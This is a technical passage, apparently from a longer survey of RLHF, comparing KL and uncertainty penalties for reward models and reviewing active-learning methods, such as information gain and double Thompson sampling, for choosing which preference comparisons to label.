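The KL penalty is still the standard control. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations used it as of 2026, and that many other forms of regularisation have appeared in research and then vanished by the next generation of models. Given that record, the benefits of an uncertainty penalty need to justify its extra complexity.

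The KL penalty has a weakness that uncertainty could address. Implementations usually add it to the reward of each sampled response as −β log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give that response. If training has halved the probability of a strange, bad response, the logarithm is −0.69 and the term becomes a small bonus. If the policy still samples that response and the reward model wrongly gives it a high score, the KL term won't counteract the error. An uncertainty penalty would, if the ensemble members disagree about the response.

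The two penalties therefore seem to work best together, as Coste and colleagues found, but the KL penalty may be unnecessary if the reward model is pessimistic enough. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to give pessimistic scores, and policies trained on those scores did better without a KL penalty than with one.

Early stopping takes no extra reward models, but the reward model's own score doesn't show when to stop. People can compare responses from successive checkpoints instead. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a substantial decline. An uncertainty penalty may make the stopping point matter less. In one of Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels and a small KL penalty, the ensemble methods remained stable for 10,000 steps.

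Of these controls, only fresh labels can correct an error shared by every member. The developer collects comparisons between the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model, and continues optimising. Sun and van der Schaar note that preference data from other policies create a mismatch that can lower performance, and new comparisons reduce it. If annotators recognise the long, empty answer as bad, a few hundred comparisons containing such answers could correct the error, whereas a penalty would leave it in place. Fresh labels can't help when the annotators prefer the empty answer.

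Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before optimisation began, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when the reward model is regularly retrained. Frequent retraining might reduce the need for a penalty by correcting errors before the policy can exploit them fully. It might also make the penalty more useful, because the policy would only need to stay close to the labelled data until the next batch of labels arrived.

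## Choosing which comparisons to label

A penalty keeps the policy away from responses for which the reward model's estimates are uncertain. A developer choosing comparisons to label should look for those same responses, because labeling them improves the model most. The developer might have a million candidate comparisons and a budget for 20,000 labels. Using the current model to choose which comparisons to label is called active learning.

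### The trouble with pairs closest to 0.5

The simplest rule is to label the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 0.5. That probability reflects total uncertainty, so the rule ranks the two autumn poems and the two compressor answers equally. But another label on the poems would be essentially random, while one on the compressor answers could rule out half of the plausible reward models. The labeling budget should therefore go to the pairs with the most epistemic uncertainty.

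*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labeling near-ties because pairs with a small reward difference are the most ambiguous and therefore informative. This is partly right, since close choices add the most curvature in the Laplace approximation for a given difference between the responses' features. But curvature also grows with that difference, and many pairs are near-ties only because the two responses are almost the same.

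With the earlier two-feature head, the rule would choose the wrong pair to label. It would choose a pair that differs by 0.1 in the tested feature alone, with a probability of 0.52, over a pair that differs by 1 in both features, with a probability of 0.73. Labelling the first pair lowers the variance of the tested feature's weight by about 0.01%, while labelling the second lowers the variance of the untested feature's weight by 16%.

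### Three heads and two pairs

Suppose a reward model has three heads, and they score four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Q | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| R | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| S | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The three heads give P probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.45 of beating Q, an average of 0.50. They give R probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.27 of beating S, an average of 0.70. A developer who wants the pair whose average is closest to 0.5 sends P and Q to the annotator.

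The largest-disagreement rule computes the variance of the heads' probabilities for each pair and picks the pair with the highest variance. The variance is 0.001 for the pair P and Q and 0.094 for the pair R and S, so this rule picks R and S.

Information-directed selection estimates how much the label should reveal about which head is right. If p̄ is the average probability and H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p, then

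information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k).

Information gain is total uncertainty minus the uncertainty that would remain if the correct head were known. It is 0.004 bits for P and Q and 0.33 bits for R and S. Choosing by information gain usually selects the same comparisons as choosing by largest disagreement, but it gives more weight to disagreement between probabilities near 0 or 1. Heads at 0.90 and 0.99 are as far apart as heads at 0.455 and 0.545, but the first pair's information gain is more than five times as large.

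Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward model from the posterior and acts as if it were correct. A comparison needs two responses, so Dwaracherla and colleagues use double Thompson sampling. It draws a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It then redraws until a head scores a different response highest, and takes that response as the second. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a random response instead. Here heads 1 and 2 score R highest and head 3 scores S highest, so the annotator again sees R and S.

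The rules choose different pairs when the responses the heads disagree about are bad. If every head scored R and S five points lower, the margins between them wouldn't change, so largest disagreement and information gain would still pick that pair. Double Thompson sampling would pick P and Q, because each would then be ranked best by some head. This avoids using a label on responses nobody would return, although P and Q are so close that it hardly matters which is better.

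On 12 simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik found that information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five of their uncertainty methods. They also tried disagreement and plain entropy, a measure of total uncertainty. Their networks were small, so the result may not carry over to language models.

### Heads with a fixed random part

All of these rules need many plausible reward models that take little compute to run. An epistemic neural network supplies them by giving the reward model an extra input z, which selects one of many small heads on a shared backbone. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a version from Google DeepMind in which the score is

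r_z = main head + fixed network z + trained network z.

The fixed network's random weights never change. Training adjusts the other network so that the main head's margin plus both networks' outputs predicts the annotators' choices. Suppose the main head gives a pair a margin of 1, and three fixed networks add 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1. If the training data cover such pairs and support a margin of 1, the trained networks learn to add −0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, so all three versions of the model give a margin of 1. If the data contain no information about the pair and the trained networks add nothing, the margins are 1.8, 0.5 and 1.1.

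The fixed networks act as a prior because their size determines how much the heads disagree where data are missing. In *RewardUQ*, the penalty that ties each head to its starting weights has a similar effect.

Asghari and colleagues used 100 fixed networks and 100 trained ones, which together added less than 5% to the number of parameters. Only the main head's errors update the backbone, which all 100 versions share, so the limit on head-only ensembles applies here too.

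### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The experiment started from Gemma 9B after supervised fine-tuning and used 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the annotator, sampling each choice from the Bradley–Terry probability. The same simulator then compared the trained policy with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows the four methods.

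| Method | Source of responses | Pair sent for labelling | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all labels |
| Periodic | Most recently trained model | Random | From scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current model | Random two of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current model | Largest disagreement among 16 | After every 64 labels |

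With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. That tenfold reduction comes from several changes together, and only the comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The information-directed method did better than the online one, which did much better than offline training. But Asghari and colleagues show the gap between the two online methods only as curves, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction comes from uncertainty. The last two methods also differ in the reward model's head, which is linear in the online method, though a larger head did not help the methods without uncertainty.

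The "affirmative nudge" belongs to online training and has nothing to do with uncertainty. For a response with probability p of beating its rival, the policy update has strength

p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive constant. If p is 0.7, the update without ε pushes the better response up with strength 0.2 and the worse one down with the same strength. With ε = 0.05, those become 0.25 up and 0.15 down. Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but both gave worse final policies. Another ablation removed the reward model and updated the policy directly from the choices, which was only somewhat better than offline training.

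It is less clear that the disagreement reflected anything learned from labels. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair is the better one to label. But they chose these pairs using the reward model's initial weights, before it had been trained on any comparisons. At that stage, disagreement between random heads mostly measures how far apart two responses are in the backbone's features. A rule that only avoids near-duplicates might achieve part of the gain, but the experiment didn't include one.

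The 1,000-fold figure in the abstract is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rate after n labels. The fits predict that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion offline labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 they collected. As the number of chosen labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the number of offline labels needed to match them grows 5,000-fold, or roughly 50 to the power of 2.2. If the true power were 2, the gain at a million labels would be 500-fold. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for planning a labelling budget.

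The 2024 predecessor by Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and used the frozen backbone and simulated annotator described earlier, with ten heads and 100 responses per prompt. With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Picking the pair with the largest disagreement worked very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting bad responses. That weakness may matter less in the 2026 experiment, where the policy improves during training and produces fewer bad responses.

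### Choosing from a fixed pool

Often the candidate comparisons already exist and the developer can only choose which to label. Melo, Tigas and colleagues studied this case with real human labels in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). Their pool held most of the 92,858 training comparisons between Reddit summaries, from the same collection Gleave and Irving used. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model.

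Information gain alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit data, and replacing the backbone with one of 70 or 140 billion parameters didn't change that. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Developers collect labels in batches, but the rule scores each pair as if it were the only one in the batch. Suppose that in each of ten near-identical pairs, the two responses differ by 1 in the untested feature of the two-feature head, where the variance is 1. The rule gives all ten pairs the same high score, but the first label lowers the variance by 0.20 and the tenth lowers it by only 0.02.

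With only about 14,000 distinct prompts in the pool, repeated prompts made up about 30% of each batch chosen by information gain. Melo and colleagues therefore added a term that favours prompts that are far, in the language model's feature space, from those already chosen. The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were outside the training data. Information gain alone also helped on the news summaries, which suggests that it identifies gaps in the data even when it fills them inefficiently. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the preference model predicted human choices and did not optimise a policy against it.

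The process reward models of Duan and colleagues also learned from a fixed pool. A solution is sent for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence is below 0.95 or the standard deviation of their probabilities is above 0.005. With half of the labels, the resulting model matched full training. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) was 0.673, 3.3 points higher than with random selection of the same number of labels.

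They then applied the rule to 1.06 million unlabelled solutions and kept 563,030, which reduced the labelling by 47%. Training on 256,000 of the selected solutions gave clearly better results than training on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. Closeness to 0.5 was useful here, unlike for poems, because when labels have little randomness, a prediction near 0.5 is a sign that the model hasn't learned enough.

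### When selection pays off

Fresh responses give a selection rule many more pairs to choose from. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, while a fixed pool may contain only a few for that prompt. Fresh responses also come from the policy whose outputs the reward model will have to score. But they don't ensure that selection beats random choice. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of direct preference optimisation and found that selected pairs had no consistent advantage over random ones. Selection also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

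Their rule, though, picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, and then the pairs with the largest reward margin, which are the pairs whose outcome the model predicts most confidently. It did not use epistemic uncertainty, so the result is a reason to doubt easily computed substitutes for epistemic uncertainty more than epistemic uncertainty itself.

| Study | Candidates | Annotator | Saving in labels |
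|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed pool | People | None, with up to 4,096 labels |
| Melo and colleagues, information gain alone | Fixed pool | People | None on Reddit |
| Melo and colleagues, with varied prompts | Fixed pool | People | 33% on Reddit, 68% on news |
| Duan and colleagues | Fixed pool | AI model | 50% |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fresh, fixed policy | Simulated | About 90% |
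| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh, improving policy | Simulated | Over 90%, including online training |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh, improving policy | AI models | None |

The number of labels probably matters as well. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the advantage of double Thompson sampling grew with the number of labels, so 4,096 may have been too few to show much. But their disagreement rule already beat random selection in the early batches, so having too few labels can't fully explain the early null result.

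Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation either. The simulated annotator of Dwaracherla and colleagues gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, near the bottom of the 60–75% agreement that Melo and colleagues report for people. Redundant batches and nearly identical ensemble members are more convincing explanations.

The largest savings all come from simulated annotators, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. With real people, the best result in the table is a 68% saving, or about a threefold gain. Developers also need to label some randomly chosen pairs, because accuracy and calibration measured only on deliberately difficult pairs are a poor guide to performance on ordinary ones.

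### Langevin draws as the source of uncertainty

Thompson sampling needs one draw from the posterior at a time, which a Langevin chain can supply by continuing from its last position. The analysis by Mazumdar and colleagues covers simple bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options. *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* (2022) extended the method to options described by features, including rewards modelled by neural networks. *Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to deep reinforcement learning, where it matched or beat leading methods on several Atari games that need a lot of exploration.

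No one appears to have used Langevin draws to choose comparisons for a language-model reward model. Wang and colleagues sampled a large reward model, but only to reweight already-labeled comparisons. Sahin and colleagues used their adapters to improve predictions. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) consider Langevin methods very hard to combine with language-model agents. They implement Thompson sampling by having one language model describe the current beliefs in words and another propose a hypothesis consistent with them.

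The main obstacle is that the posterior changes with every label. According to *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025), each change requires a new round of sampling steps, and computing the gradients requires all the earlier data. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. One independent draw per round, with ten passes through the accumulated data for each draw, would need about 31 million gradients, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours at the speed estimated for the nine-billion-weight Gemma model. Starting each round from the previous draw could reduce this a lot, but the proof that a fixed number of steps is enough doesn't cover neural networks.

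Sampling only the last layer is far more practical, though still slower than the alternatives. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, a last-layer sampler took over 40 times as long as their own method because the chain needed more than a thousand steps after every label. With a frozen backbone, as in the 2024 experiment, a developer could store the features once and replace the ten heads with ten draws from a chain. If the backbone keeps training, as in the 2026 experiment, the stored features go out of date after every batch, so the developer would have to recompute them before sampling again.
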